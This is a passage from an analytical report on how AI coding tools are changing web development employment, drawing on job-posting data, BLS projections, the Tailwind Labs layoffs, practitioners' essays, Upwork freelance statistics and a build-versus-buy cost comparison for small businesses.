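A restaurant chain that advertised for a front-end developer in 2023 may have advertised nearly the same job in 2025 as "full-stack developer" and added a line about databases. TalentNeuron's figures would show one fewer front-end posting and one more full-stack posting, although the chain still wanted one person to build its booking pages.

Relabelling could explain the whole fall in front-end postings only if there were enough full-stack postings to begin with, but LeadDev gives only percentages. If employers had advertised 100 jobs of each kind in January 2024, they would have advertised 75 front-end and 109 full-stack jobs a year later, a combined fall of 8%. The rise in full-stack postings would offset the fall in front-end postings only if full-stack postings were about 2.8 times as common in January 2024.

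Jobs could be lost even if the total number of front-end and full-stack postings stayed steady. An employer that used to hire a front-end developer and a back-end developer might now hire one full-stack developer to do both jobs. Researchers would have to count back-end postings as well to detect this.

The text of job advertisements would be a better guide than their titles. Wang and colleagues' method for identifying tasks in US postings could be used to count every advertisement that asks for interface work, whatever its title. That count would fall if employers needed fewer people for interface work, but stay level if they were only relabelling jobs.

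Career records, such as the LinkedIn profiles that Revelio Labs compiles, could show whether front-end developers are being displaced or only relabelled. If they are being relabelled, they would become full-stack developers at the same employer. If they are being displaced, more of them would leave web development and fewer beginners would replace them. The records would not show how people divide their time. One full-stack developer may spend four days a week on interfaces and another only half a day, and measuring this difference would take time records or a survey repeated over several years.

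### Back-end and design work in the same job

Employers seem to be changing the work as well as the job titles. Pave reports that they now routinely expect mid-level web developers to be full-stack. More front-end jobs also require database work, deployment to cloud servers and the design of APIs, the agreed formats programs use to request data from each other. For the booking form, the same person would build the page, define how it requests available tables from the server, and put both online.

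The front-end role is also expanding towards design. Roman Martynenko, a front-end specialist at the start-up Henry AI, told LeadDev that the company now asks front-end applicants for "product sense", skill in user-experience design and the ability to deal with people outside the engineering team. He expects the role to move closer to design. These requirements might protect front-end developers, because Deng and colleagues found that even the best models produce middling visual design.

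Designers are moving toward coding. Webster, in *The UX Designer's Nightmare*, writes that from early 2026 advertisements for user-experience (UX) designers increasingly asked for prototypes ready for real use. Some recruiters want a designer who can generate a React component with AI and add it to the company's code. Webster is an experienced designer, but the claim rests on an impression of LinkedIn rather than a count of advertisements. A UX designer at a mid-sized technology company gave a similar account in 404 Media's *Software Developers Say AI Is Rotting Their Brains*. The company had told staff to use AI agents for broad changes across its codebase, and the designer saw no way to judge whether so much code was secure or well written.

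Webster thinks the combined job will produce people who are average at both halves. A designer can prompt for a toggle switch that looks right and works with a mouse, but may not notice that a keyboard user can't reach it. When the switch breaks, the designer can't find out why. Webster cites a controlled study in which people who coded with AI help scored 17% lower on a test of understanding than people who coded by hand, with the widest gap in debugging. Engineers then have to repair the designers' work, which uses up some of the time the company saved.

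Webster would rather pair designers with engineers. The designer would prompt for accessibility and the steps a user goes through, and the engineer for the structure and speed of the code. Both would start from components the company has already made accessible. This keeps the front-end developer's job but costs the employer two salaries. An employer that thinks an average interface is good enough has an obvious reason to pay only one, and this becomes less risky as agents improve.

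### The official projections

The Bureau of Labor Statistics projects that US employment of web developers and digital designers will grow 5% between 2025 and 2035, compared with 3% for all occupations. That would add 11,300 jobs, with 8,000 for interface designers (6% growth) and 3,300 for web developers (nearly 4%). Its previous projection, for 2024 to 2034, was 7% growth for the two occupations together, according to Pave. On the current base of 220,100 jobs, the lower rate means about 4,400 fewer new jobs over ten years.

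The Bureau first projects how many people each industry will employ, and then how each occupation's share of that industry's staff will change. Suppose an industry has 100,000 workers, of whom 1,000 are web developers. If the industry grows 10% and the share stays at 1%, it will have 1,100 web developers. If the Bureau expects better tools to cut the share to 0.95%, it projects 1,045 web developers, which is growth of 4.5% instead of 10%.

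The Bureau expects the growth of online shopping to raise demand for web developers, but says AI and better development tools may soften that growth, partly by making web developers more productive and letting people in other occupations do basic web tasks. It does not estimate the size of this effect, so outsiders can't tell how much of the cut from 7% to 5% comes from AI.

The Bureau published a ranking of occupations by AI exposure alongside the projections, and web developers are in the top group, "very high". The ranking combines five outside sources, according to the technology news site TechInformed. Three compare what AI can do with the tasks or abilities an occupation requires, and two use records of what people do with Claude and Microsoft Copilot. Programmers use such tools heavily, which probably raises web developers' ranking.

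The Bureau warns against reading the ranking as a forecast of employment, and the ranking does not distinguish automation from augmentation. Customer service representatives are also in the top group, but the Bureau projects that their employment will fall 5%, or 141,800 jobs, because it expects computers to handle more conversations with customers. The two occupations' projections differ because of the Bureau's judgement about demand and how companies will use AI, neither of which can be determined from the exposure score.

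The projected growth of 3,300 jobs over a decade is hard to reconcile with Pave's figures, which show web developers' share of hires at the companies it covers falling by two thirds in little more than two years. Both could be right if web development jobs grow at employers outside Pave's data, such as schools and small firms, or if hiring recovers. The Bureau's next projections are due in 2027 and may better reflect agents, which most companies had barely adopted in 2025, the base year of the current projection.

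### The layoffs at Tailwind Labs

Tailwind Labs makes Tailwind CSS, a free set of ready-made styles for web pages. In January 2026 its chief executive, Adam Wathan, wrote in a GitHub comment that 75% of the engineering team had lost their jobs "because of the brutal impact AI has had on our business" (reprinted in Willison, 2026). Wathan told the software company Tighten's podcast that this meant three of the four engineers (Tighten, *AI's Impact on Open Source Funding*).

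The company behind Tailwind earned most of its money by selling website templates and components for a one-time payment of a few hundred dollars. AI hurt those sales in two ways. People who needed a menu or a pricing page began asking an AI tool for one. They also asked AI their questions about Tailwind instead of reading the documentation, where the company advertised its products. Traffic to the documentation fell about 40% from early 2023, and revenue fell by close to 80%. Meanwhile, more people than ever were using Tailwind, partly because AI tools use it to build web pages.

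The decline was slow enough that Wathan missed it at first. In Startups for the Rest of Us' *What happens when AI starts competing with your open source business?*, he recalled thinking each month that revenue had reached its lowest point. When he plotted the figures towards the end of 2025, monthly revenue was falling by about $15,000 each month, and the company was six or seven months from being unable to pay its staff.

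Wathan told Startups for the Rest of Us that AI was "a big part of the story" but probably not all of it. In early 2023 developers were still discovering Tailwind and switching to it. Nearly all have since heard of it, and a company that charges each customer once needs a steady supply of new ones. More competitors, some free, have also appeared. The decline began when chatbots were much worse at building interfaces than they are now, so AI probably explains less of the early decline than of the later one.

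The publicity brought in enough sponsors to cover the company's expenses. In September 2026 the company joined Shopify, an e-commerce company. Wathan says in *Tailwind Labs is joining Shopify* that the move will give the framework a stable home. Nichols (2026) reports in *Tailwind finds “stable, long-term home” with Shopify acquisition* that Shopify is taking the team in-house.

Three jobs are too few to affect any statistic. They disappeared because customers stopped buying the interface parts that the engineers made, not because Wathan replaced the engineers with agents that wrote their code. The customers' own tools could produce something similar. A measure of exposure based on the tasks inside a job would not capture this kind of loss. Other companies that sell website themes or ready-made components face the same risk.

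People who teach front-end work describe a similar loss. Josh Comeau predicted in a 2023 essay that front-end developers would stay in work. In July 2026, Willison (2026) quoted Comeau as saying that Comeau's new course on web animation was on track to sell about a third as many copies as usual. Other course makers had told Comeau that their revenue was down by more than half. Comeau thinks AI is the biggest reason, because some people doubt that developer jobs will last long enough to justify a course and others can have a chatbot teach them.

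### What web developers report

Sacha Greif's State of Web Dev AI survey collected answers from 7,258 developers in early 2026. *The Most Concerning AI Risk of 2026* (Greif, 2026) reports that the average share of respondents' code generated by AI tools rose from 28% in 2025 to 54%. Another summary, quoted in beSpacific's *State of Web Dev AI survey*, puts the 2026 average at 56%. Respondents who produce nearly all their code with AI went from the second-smallest group to the largest, and the share who use AI "constantly" rose from 11% to 21%.

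Respondents' top worry about AI was job loss. Their biggest complaint in day-to-day use was that the tools make things up or get them wrong, an answer the survey had not offered the year before. In *The State of AI for Web Development*, Greif (2026) told a conference in June that cost was the only problem listed in both years that had got worse.

Greif warns that a survey about AI attracts developers who already use it, so the true average share of code written by AI is probably lower than 54%. The survey also doesn't measure how much work is left for people. Developers who have left the field are unlikely to answer a survey about web development tools, so the results are a poor guide to how many have lost their jobs. But many respondents let AI write most of their code and presumably still work as developers, so heavy use of AI doesn't by itself eliminate the job.

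### Lawson on lost expertise

Lawson (2026) argues in *The asteroid currently hitting frontend web development* that AI has made much front-end expertise nearly obsolete. Nolan Lawson once worked on a browser's performance team and spent years explaining to other developers how browsers process CSS. Lawson gave Claude Sonnet a favourite puzzle and told it not to search the internet. In the puzzle, a page is slow, and a recording shows that the browser spends its time on "style" (working out which CSS rules apply to each element) and little on "layout" (working out where each element goes). Lawson has repeatedly seen experienced developers get this puzzle wrong.

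Claude's answer was good. It identified the usual cause, a change near the top of the page that forces the browser to recheck everything below it. Switching the whole page to a dark colour scheme could do this. The answer also named the Chrome setting that lists the slowest rules. Lawson now gives such recordings to Claude Code at work, with good results.

Lawson expects companies to invest less in front-end knowledge for several reasons. People are more willing to let agents write interfaces unsupervised because a faulty component usually breaks one page, while a faulty database change can destroy data. Knowing which framework is most pleasant to work with has also become less valuable. The code editor company Cursor moved its interface from the Solid framework to React because agents are best at React. New CSS shorthand matters less too, because an agent can write three lines about as easily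 as one.

One reader objected that back-end code is easier for AI because the expected inputs and outputs are fixed, while anybody can see a crooked box on a page. Lawson replied that back-end faults are the ones that wake developers at two in the morning. Companies care both about how well AI does the work, which was the reader's point, and about how much harm a mistake does, which was Lawson's. Front-end work looks vulnerable on both counts, because Tran and colleagues traced few failures to display and navigation, and a mistake on a restaurant's menu page does little harm.

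Lawson does see some work left. Agents tend to build elaborate applications where a few plain pages would do, so somebody has to choose the simpler design. Companies will want sites that AI agents can read easily, and some will pay experts to fix vibe-coded sites that have become important to the business. Lawson is least sure of the repair work, because applications may be able to repair themselves by 2027 or 2028. Lawson advises front-end developers looking for a new direction to move towards design.

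Lawson's essay gives evidence about the value of front-end knowledge. It contains no employment figures, and Lawson no longer works on front-end code. Developers who lose an advantage over their colleagues can still keep their jobs, although it becomes harder for them to ask for higher pay.

### Whether Comeau has changed position

Comeau has changed his mind about the tools but still thinks developers are needed. In *The Post-Developer Era*, Comeau (2025) compared using an agent to driving with cruise control, where the car drifts out of its lane unless somebody keeps a hand on the wheel. He still wrote most of his code himself and thought progress in AI was becoming incremental. He blamed the poor job market on high interest rates, layoffs that had left many skilled people looking for work, and employers who wrongly believed AI was about to replace developers. He thought there might be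 a "developer renaissance" within a year or two, once employers realized their mistake.

A year later, Comeau (2026), in *The elephant in the room*, called AI models "shockingly good" at many programming tasks, and often good enough. He had still seen no evidence that they would make developers unnecessary, because the best results he knew of came from experts. His main example is Matt Perry, who makes animation tools for web developers. Perry aimed to close 60 issues, such as bug reports and feature requests, in the first quarter of 2026 and closed 160. He also finished a major reorganisation of the code, planned for the second quarter, in one January afternoon. On a forum for vibe coders, Comeau found many people stuck after a promising start. One had spent three hours prompting an AI tool to fix a fault, then opened the file and corrected it in 30 seconds.

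Comeau concludes that AI multiplies the skill a person already has. The examples are weak evidence for this, because success stories tend to feature experts, while forum posts tend to come from people who are stuck. Anthropic's study of Claude Code sessions supports only part of the claim. Novices at a task did much worse than everyone else, but people outside software did almost as well as programmers. A modest understanding of the problem may therefore be enough to build a simple website.

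Comeau also has a financial interest in the answer, since his courses sell better if people think front-end skills have a future. He acknowledges this in *What's the point of learning this stuff?* (2025). His sales have since fallen and, as far as his published statements show, he hasn't given up the argument.

The renaissance has only partly arrived. Job postings for software developers have partly recovered, mostly for senior roles, but by early 2026 web developers' share of new hires at the companies Pave covers had reached its lowest reported level. OpenAI was offering front-end developers between $255,000 and $450,000 in 2025, according to LeadDev, but an employer can pay a few experts that much even while the occupation shrinks.

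Comeau's argument best supports the claim that companies will still need developers, but it doesn't establish how many. Perry closed nearly three times as many issues as he had planned. If a company has only 160 issues to close, it still needs a developer like Perry, but it may no longer need a second one.

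## Freelance web work and clients who build for themselves

Freelancers probably feel the effect of AI tools before employees do, because a client who no longer needs a web developer can stop posting jobs. On Upwork, one of the largest freelance marketplaces, clients posted about a quarter fewer jobs in spring 2026 than in summer 2025, and the category that includes web development lost more postings than any other. Clients' total spending has fallen much less. Nobody has measured how many of the missing clients built their own websites.

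### Why freelance work shows effects early

When hiring falls, a company's staff shrinks slowly because almost everyone already employed stays, but freelancers have to keep winning new work. Siddiq and Zhang (2026), in *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization*, followed 49,610 Upwork freelancers, who won an average of about two contracts each per quarter. Counting each freelancer's quarters separately, just over half passed without a new contract.

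A freelancer who builds twelve small sites a year, each for a different client, would lose three jobs if a quarter of those clients used an app builder instead. An agency employee who builds the same twelve sites would first notice a lighter workload.

Platforms also keep public, dated records of what clients ask for, which makes them easier to study than private hiring, but they cover only part of the market. In a survey by the hosting company 20i, reported by webhosting.today (2026), web designers named freelance marketplaces as a source of clients 17% of the time, about as often as social media (18%), search engines (17%) and referrals (15%). If a shop owner who would once have asked a friend to recommend a designer now uses an app builder instead, Upwork has no record of the change. A missing post also does not always mean that AI did the work, because the client may have hired elsewhere,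 gone back to a freelancer they already knew, or run short of money.

### The first studies after ChatGPT

Demirci, Hannane and Zhu (2025), in *Who Is AI Replacing?*, compared postings for work that AI can easily automate, mainly writing and coding, with postings for work that depends more on manual skills. After ChatGPT came out, postings for the automatable work fell 21% relative to the others. Postings for software, website and app development fell by about that much, and postings for writing fell by about 30%.

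At that time ChatGPT could write the code for a page but could not run it, check it or put it online. Clients who stopped posting web jobs were therefore probably dropping small tasks, such as a script or a fix, more often than whole sites. Malo and colleagues add that such tasks may also change or move to other suppliers, so a missing post does not show that the client built anything.

Teutloff and colleagues (2025), in *Winners and Losers of Generative AI*, sorted freelance postings into narrow skill groups and had an AI model judge whether ChatGPT would replace each skill, complement it or have no effect on it. Demand for replaceable skills such as writing and translation fell 20% to 50% below its earlier trend, with the largest drop in jobs lasting one to three weeks. Demand for machine-learning programming rose 24%, and demand for chatbot development nearly tripled. Demand for beginners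 fell even in skills that AI complements.

Software work therefore appeared on both sides. A freelancer who built restaurant websites could in principle build restaurant chatbots instead, but chatbots require different skills, and clients increasingly wanted freelancers who already had them.

### Reputation counts for less

Siddiq and Zhang's study covers 2.26 million contracts from January 2021 to March 2026, including the first months in which coding agents worked well. They asked whether clients still reward freelancers for human capital, meaning skills, education, experience and reputation. Upwork profiles show clients four kinds of information: freelancers' descriptions of themselves, their education and past jobs, their ratings and reviews, and their hourly rates. For every quarter, the researchers predicted each freelancer's number of contracts from this information and calculated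 how much each kind raised or lowered the prediction. They then compared the changes after ChatGPT's release between categories with high and low exposure to AI.

Freelancers' contracts in translation, the most exposed work, fell about 7% relative to unexposed work, and 9.6% in the year to March 2026. The combined importance of the three kinds of human capital fell 7.8% (10.1% in the final year), while the importance of price rose 1.1% (1.8% in the final year). Siddiq and Zhang acknowledge that part of this result is arithmetic, because the changes in these four factors have to add up to the fall in contracts. The arithmetic does not explain why price moved in the opposite direction from the rest.

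A more direct test examined which freelancers won contracts. Before ChatGPT, those with strong profiles won more than those with weak ones. By the final year, that gap had narrowed by 10.3% more in the most exposed work than in unexposed work. Contracts had also shifted towards cheaper freelancers by 7.9%, although the shift over the whole period since ChatGPT was too small to be reliable. Contracts would have shifted towards more expensive freelancers if clients had begun treating a high price as a sign of quality.

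To test whether these patterns could be due to chance, Siddiq and Zhang shuffled the exposure scores among 102 types of work 2,000 times. A final-year change as large as the real one appeared in 17% of the shuffles for profiles and 12% for price, but both appeared together in only 0.5%. The case that clients now see freelancers as more interchangeable therefore depends on the two findings together.

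For web work, the exposure scores imply a modest effect. Front-end, WordPress and general web development score 0.308, compared with 0.8 for translation and 0.053 for full-stack development. If the effect grows in proportion to the score, front-end freelancers' contracts in the final year would be about 4% lower than contracts in unexposed work, and full-stack freelancers' contracts would be less than 1% lower.

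The true figures are probably larger. The scores count only tasks whose completion time a language model alone could cut by at least half, so they leave out agents that run and correct their own code. They also give graphic design a score of zero, which is hard to defend now that image generators exist. The sample may also miss some losses, because it includes only people whose profiles were still visible in March 2026 and so excludes web developers who gave up and closed their accounts. It also excludes anyone who joined after 2022, including the low-priced newcomers with AI tools who may have gained the most.

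An established web freelancer with 200 good reviews may no longer be able to charge $80 an hour when a newcomer charges $25 and the client expects both to have the same AI agent write the site.

### Fewer postings in 2026

According to MarketBeat's *Upwork Q1 2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026), Upwork chief executive Hayden Brown said that, starting in late February, war and political instability slowed larger contracts, while faster adoption of AI reduced activity on contracts of $500 or less. Brown called AI "marginally a net headwind" for now, in the words of Barchart's *Upwork Q1 Earnings Call Highlights*, but expected it to help the company in the long run.

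The company also estimated that work at risk from AI made up about 10% of clients' spending, down from 11% a year earlier, according to index.vn's *Upwork Q1 Earnings Call Highlights*. This decline isn't necessarily reassuring, because the share would also fall if clients had already stopped buying such work. Similarly, the 5% rise in spending per active client that Upwork (2026) reported could reflect small clients leaving, which raises the average.

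Independent counts of postings show that the market has shrunk but differ on which end shrank most. *扒了自由职业平台的数据，我发现普通人赚外快越来越难了* (2026), an article on the Chinese business news site Huxiu, draws on counts by the data firm Vollna. Postings fell in 11 of 12 categories in 2025, including by 32% in writing and 27% in IT and networking. Jobs for beginners fell from nearly 15% of postings in 2024 to less than 9% in 2025.

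In *The Upwork market in Q2 2026*, Ovcharenko (2026) counted 448,118 job postings from April to June, 14.2% fewer than in the previous quarter and 27% fewer than in the third quarter of 2025. Ovcharenko founded GigRadar, which sells software for bidding on Upwork jobs. Postings for web, mobile and software development fell by about 24,500 from the previous quarter, a third of the total decline. Ovcharenko argues that AI is not eliminating the cheapest jobs, because postings for the largest jobs fell fastest.

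| Source | Period | Small or beginner jobs | Large or expert jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upwork's management | From late February 2026 | AI cut activity on contracts of $500 or less | War and instability slowed larger contracts |
| Vollna, in Huxiu | First half of 2026 | Beginner jobs down 29.3% | Whole market down 19.1% |
| Ovcharenko | Second quarter of 2026 against the first | Jobs under $100 down 12.2%, beginner jobs down 10.9% | Jobs over $5,000 down 18.8%, expert jobs down 19.1% |

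Timing may explain much of the disagreement. If small jobs dropped sharply in March, as Upwork's account implies, the first quarter was already low, and the fall from there to the second quarter would look mild. Ovcharenko also notes that postings from France fell 31% and from the United Kingdom 18%, while postings from India fell 4% and from Pakistan rose 6%. That pattern fits an economic slowdown in rich countries better than it fits AI, though clients in rich countries may also have adopted AI tools sooner.

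Upwork and Ovcharenko assume that the jobs AI threatens are the cheap ones. That was fair when AI could only write snippets, but it is a weaker assumption now that Claude Fable 5.2 can build a Vibe Code Bench application for about $22. Some of those applications would once have been jobs worth thousands of dollars. Part of the fall in jobs over $5,000 could therefore be work that clients gave to agents, but those jobs can't be told apart in the counts from ones that clients postponed because of the economy.

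The small jobs that remain pay about the same as before. The median budget for a fixed-price job under $500 was $74.90 in the first quarter and $74.62 in the second, so in Ovcharenko's view AI is "deleting jobs, not discounting them". This is consistent with the shift towards cheaper freelancers, because a client can post the same budget and then choose somebody cheaper. In web, mobile and software development, the median fixed budget was $163, so more than half of the fixed-price jobs there fall in the range where Upwork reports losses to AI.

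Freelancers also compete harder for this work than for almost any other. Web, mobile and software jobs drew 57.4% of the bids that GigRadar's customers sent, but clients opened only 13.8% of those proposals and replied to 3.7%. Upwork charges freelancers to bid, so each first reply cost about $51 in fees, compared with $18 in engineering. A freelancer who turned one reply in four into a job would spend about $205 in fees per job, more than the median budget. GigRadar's customers are agencies that bid in volume, so a freelancer who chooses jobs carefully may do much better.

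Client spending has fallen less than job postings have. In the latest quarter that Malo and colleagues cover, Upwork had 4.1% fewer active clients than a year earlier, and total client spending was 3.6% lower. Many of the missing posts were probably for small jobs or would never have led to a hire. Fiverr, a marketplace known for small fixed-price services, had 21.9% fewer active buyers and 15.5% less marketplace revenue, and its managers partly blamed AI for weak demand in the work that is easiest to automate. Neither company's figures separate web work from the rest.

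### The claim that web jobs have halved

Udinmwen (2026) reports in TechRadar's *The collapse of web coding gigs is getting ugly* that postings for WordPress, HTML and PHP work have fallen by more than 50%. (PHP is the language in which most of WordPress is written.) Nobody seems to have published the count behind this figure, and it is hard to compare with others without the platform and dates. The reported fall is about twice the one GigRadar measured across all of Upwork over nine months.

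Counting jobs by skill can also mislead. In the second quarter of 2026, an older Upwork field that lists the skills each job needs lost 15% of its labels, so Ovcharenko had to change methods. A count of jobs labelled "HTML" could therefore fall even if clients wanted just as many websites. Clients may also be less likely to name a language when they expect AI to write the code. Postings for routine website work have probably fallen a good deal, but the 50% figure is too poorly documented to use as an estimate of lost work.

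### Which web skills still earn money

Front-end work looks much healthier in Upwork's own ranking. Upwork (2026) ranks front-end development third among in-demand coding and web skills for 2026, behind full-stack development and web design and ahead of mobile apps and back-end development. The ranking is based on freelancers' earnings from American clients on jobs completed in 2025.

The ranking measures the size of each skill's market, not its growth, so front-end work could keep third place while shrinking. A separate list of the fastest-growing coding skills puts AI integration first (up 178%), chatbot development second (71%) and firmware third (14%). Front-end development is not on that list, so its earnings grew by at most 14% and may have fallen. The data end in December 2025, before the fall in postings that Upwork described to investors.

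Ovcharenko found that postings for work that needs a live person fell only 1.6% in the second quarter, while postings for work delivered as a file fell 19.9%. Wireframes and mock-ups, the sketches designers make before a page is built, fell 36.8%. Videography, which needs someone on site, grew 5.8%. This suggests that web freelancers may find it easier to sell a restaurant photography or staff training than a web page, though GigRadar did not test this.

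Clients also seem to respond to seeing the freelancer. Proposals that linked to a short video got a reply 11.3% of the time, compared with 3.3% for those that linked to code on GitHub. The GitHub link may not be the cause of the lower rate, because web and software freelancers probably send most of those links and get few replies anyway. Still, code is of little use to a shop owner who can't read it.

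AI work is not an easy alternative for freelancers. Vollna found that almost half of the AI-related jobs in IT and networking asked for expert experience. According to Huxiu, the number of Upwork contracts for generative AI and creative production rose 90% in a year, but average payment per contract fell 13%.

### A shop owner's choice

Malo and colleagues offer a way to work out when a customer should build software instead of buying it. Over a period of T months, they write the cost of buying as

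Σp + I + A + S

where Σp is the total of the monthly prices, I is the cost of connecting the software to other systems, A is administration, and S is the cost of being locked in to a supplier. The cost of building is

B + V + M + Σ(h + m) + λF

B is the cost of the first build, V of checking that it works, and M of moving from the old system. h and m are the monthly costs of hosting and maintenance, and λF is the expected cost of failure. The customer should build if this total, plus an adjustment Δ for things hard to price, such as convenience and trust, is lower than the cost of buying.

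They had organisations and professional buyers in mind, but the comparison also works for a shop owner who needs a website with a catalogue and an order form. The table treats hiring a freelancer as buying, covers three years, and values the owner's time at $30 an hour. All the numbers are invented for illustration.

| Cost over three years (illustrative) | Hire a freelancer | Use an app builder |
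|---|---|---|
| Price: $1,500 for the site, then $30 a month | $2,580 | |
| I: connecting card payments and the stock list | $100 | |
| A: 10 hours of briefing and emails | $300 | |
| S: difficulty of changing freelancer later | $100 | |
| B: 15 hours, plus $50 for the app builder | | $500 |
| V: 5 hours of checking | | $150 |
| M: 2 hours moving the web address and photographs | | $60 |
| h: hosting at $25 a month | | $900 |
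| m: half an hour of upkeep a month | | $540 |
| λF: a 10% chance of a $3,000 loss | | $300 |
| **Total** | **$3,080** | **$2,450** |

With these numbers the owner saves $630 by building, but that result is sensitive to the inputs. Building takes 40 hours of the owner's time and hiring takes 10, so hiring becomes cheaper if the owner's time is worth more than about $51 an hour, or if the chance of the $3,000 loss rises above 31%. An owner who collects customers' addresses and card payments might reasonably worry about a risk that high, because audits have found security faults in vibe-coded applications. The formula counts failure only on the building side, so Δ has to account for the chance that a freelancer's site fails too.

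Coding agents have reduced the effort of building software the most. A business owner might once have needed months to learn enough to build an order form, but non-programmers who use Claude Code now succeed almost as often as programmers. The effort of checking and maintaining the software, and the risk that it fails, have probably fallen less, because they depend on knowing what could go wrong. Malo and colleagues leave open whether better agents reduce that effort and risk.

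The option to build can lower freelancers' fees even when clients don't use it. In this example, the freelancer would have to cut the $1,500 fee to $870 to match the cost of building. Suppose a coding agent cuts the freelancer's own time from ten hours to six and the fee falls in proportion, to $900. Hiring then costs the owner $2,480 in total, which leaves almost no reason to build instead. The freelancer keeps the client but needs about two thirds more clients to earn the same income.

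For many owners, a template site is cheaper than either option. On similar assumptions, one at $20 a month costs about $1,450 over three years, including 21 hours of the owner's time and $100 for lock-in. An owner who moves from a template to an app builder takes no work from a freelancer. Freelancers can lose only clients whose needs don't fit a template but are simple enough for the owner to describe and check, such as a florist who wants customers to choose the flowers in a bouquet one by one.

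### How many small businesses build their own sites

Small businesses were doing much of this work themselves before agents improved. In a 2025 survey by Clutch, a directory of agencies, 41% of small-business sites used do-it-yourself builders such as Wix and Squarespace, 34% used WordPress or Shopify, and 12% were custom-built. Outside partners had built 45% of the sites, staff 37%, and owners 8%.

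The 45% is the work that outside developers and agencies stand to lose. Some of it is safer than it looks, because a business may hire somebody to set up a Squarespace site even though the tool is meant for beginners. Such a customer is paying to avoid the task and may keep paying after it gets easier.

According to Udinmwen, 53% of small business owners were using AI to make their own websites by October 2026, saving an average of $850. A survey a year earlier put the share at 8%, but the two surveys probably asked different questions, so the figures may not be comparable. For example, an owner who lets Wix's AI draft a page may count as building with AI in one survey and as using a do-it-yourself builder in the other. The average saving also doesn't show how many owners would otherwise have paid a developer.

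Website and hosting companies are making it easier for clients to build their own sites. webhosting.today reports that Wix and Squarespace have added AI site generation, that the hosting company DreamHost offers an AI builder for WordPress, and that WordPress.com introduced an AI assistant in February 2026. A shop owner can now come across an AI builder while buying a web address, before considering hiring a developer.

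### Whether customers are leaving software companies

Malo and colleagues looked for signs of the same switch among buyers of commercial software. Their evidence mostly concerns organisations and office tools, so it applies only indirectly to freelance web work, but theirs is the broadest attempt to check whether customers who can build their own software stop buying it.

The strongest evidence of switching from buying software to building it comes from a McKinsey survey of 1,719 people in May and June 2026. About 32% reported that their organisation had decided not to buy at least one software product or feature because it could build the function itself with coding agents. A single forgone purchase was enough to count, and the survey didn't measure how much money was involved or whether the homemade tools still worked months later. One company, Lucid, described building an account-research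 tool called Archie after looking at commercial ones. Lucid also mentioned code review, security work, running costs and uncertainty about maintenance.

Other figures suggest that most buying continues. Of the 13,338 respondents to Stack Overflow's 2026 survey who built software in-house, 77.3% made small scripts, 63.0% made internal tools for their team, and only 18.6% were replacing paid vendors. Installs of two commercial products through Homebrew, a tool for installing software on Macs, also grew. Yearly installs of Notion, a notes and planning app, rose from 6,140 in 2019 to 60,782 in 2026, and an open-source alternative reached only 2.4% of that number. The exception was Bruno, a free rival to the developer tool Postman, which reached 54% of Postman's installs. But Bruno predates ChatGPT, and Postman's installs also rose.

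US investment figures are consistent with this. Custom software, which companies pay outsiders to write, fell from 39.7% of software investment in 2022 to 37.1% in 2025. This is the closest national figure to what freelancers and web agencies sell. The rest of the investment was in software that companies write for themselves, which fell from 14.0% to 13.3%, and packaged software, which rose from 46.3% to 49.6%. The fall in custom software's share is small, and because total investment also changed, it does not mean that companies spent less.

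These figures may also miss homemade software. The government values software that companies write for themselves by what they pay their developers. If the same staff use agents to build twice as many tools, the recorded investment doesn't change, and a shop owner who builds a website in the evenings adds nothing to it.

Public projects show that people are building alternatives to software they could buy. Malo and colleagues searched for open-source alternatives to 12 commercial products and found 575 that passed an automatic check, though they consider that number an upper limit. One group using AI agents created 12 applications in about a week, aimed at products such as Photoshop and Excel. In its plans, the group rated the median application only 50% ready for real work. A customer who needs a dependable spreadsheet would still buy one, but a florist might accept an order form that is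 far from perfect.

Malo and colleagues propose checking again in 2028 whether more than 18.6% of in-house builders are replacing paid vendors, and in 2031 whether the vendors easiest to imitate have had to cut prices or have lost revenue. Researchers could run a similar test for freelance web work by asking small businesses each year who built their site, what they paid, and whether they had considered hiring somebody. The last question matters most because it would separate owners who replaced a developer from those who would otherwise have used a template or gone without a site.
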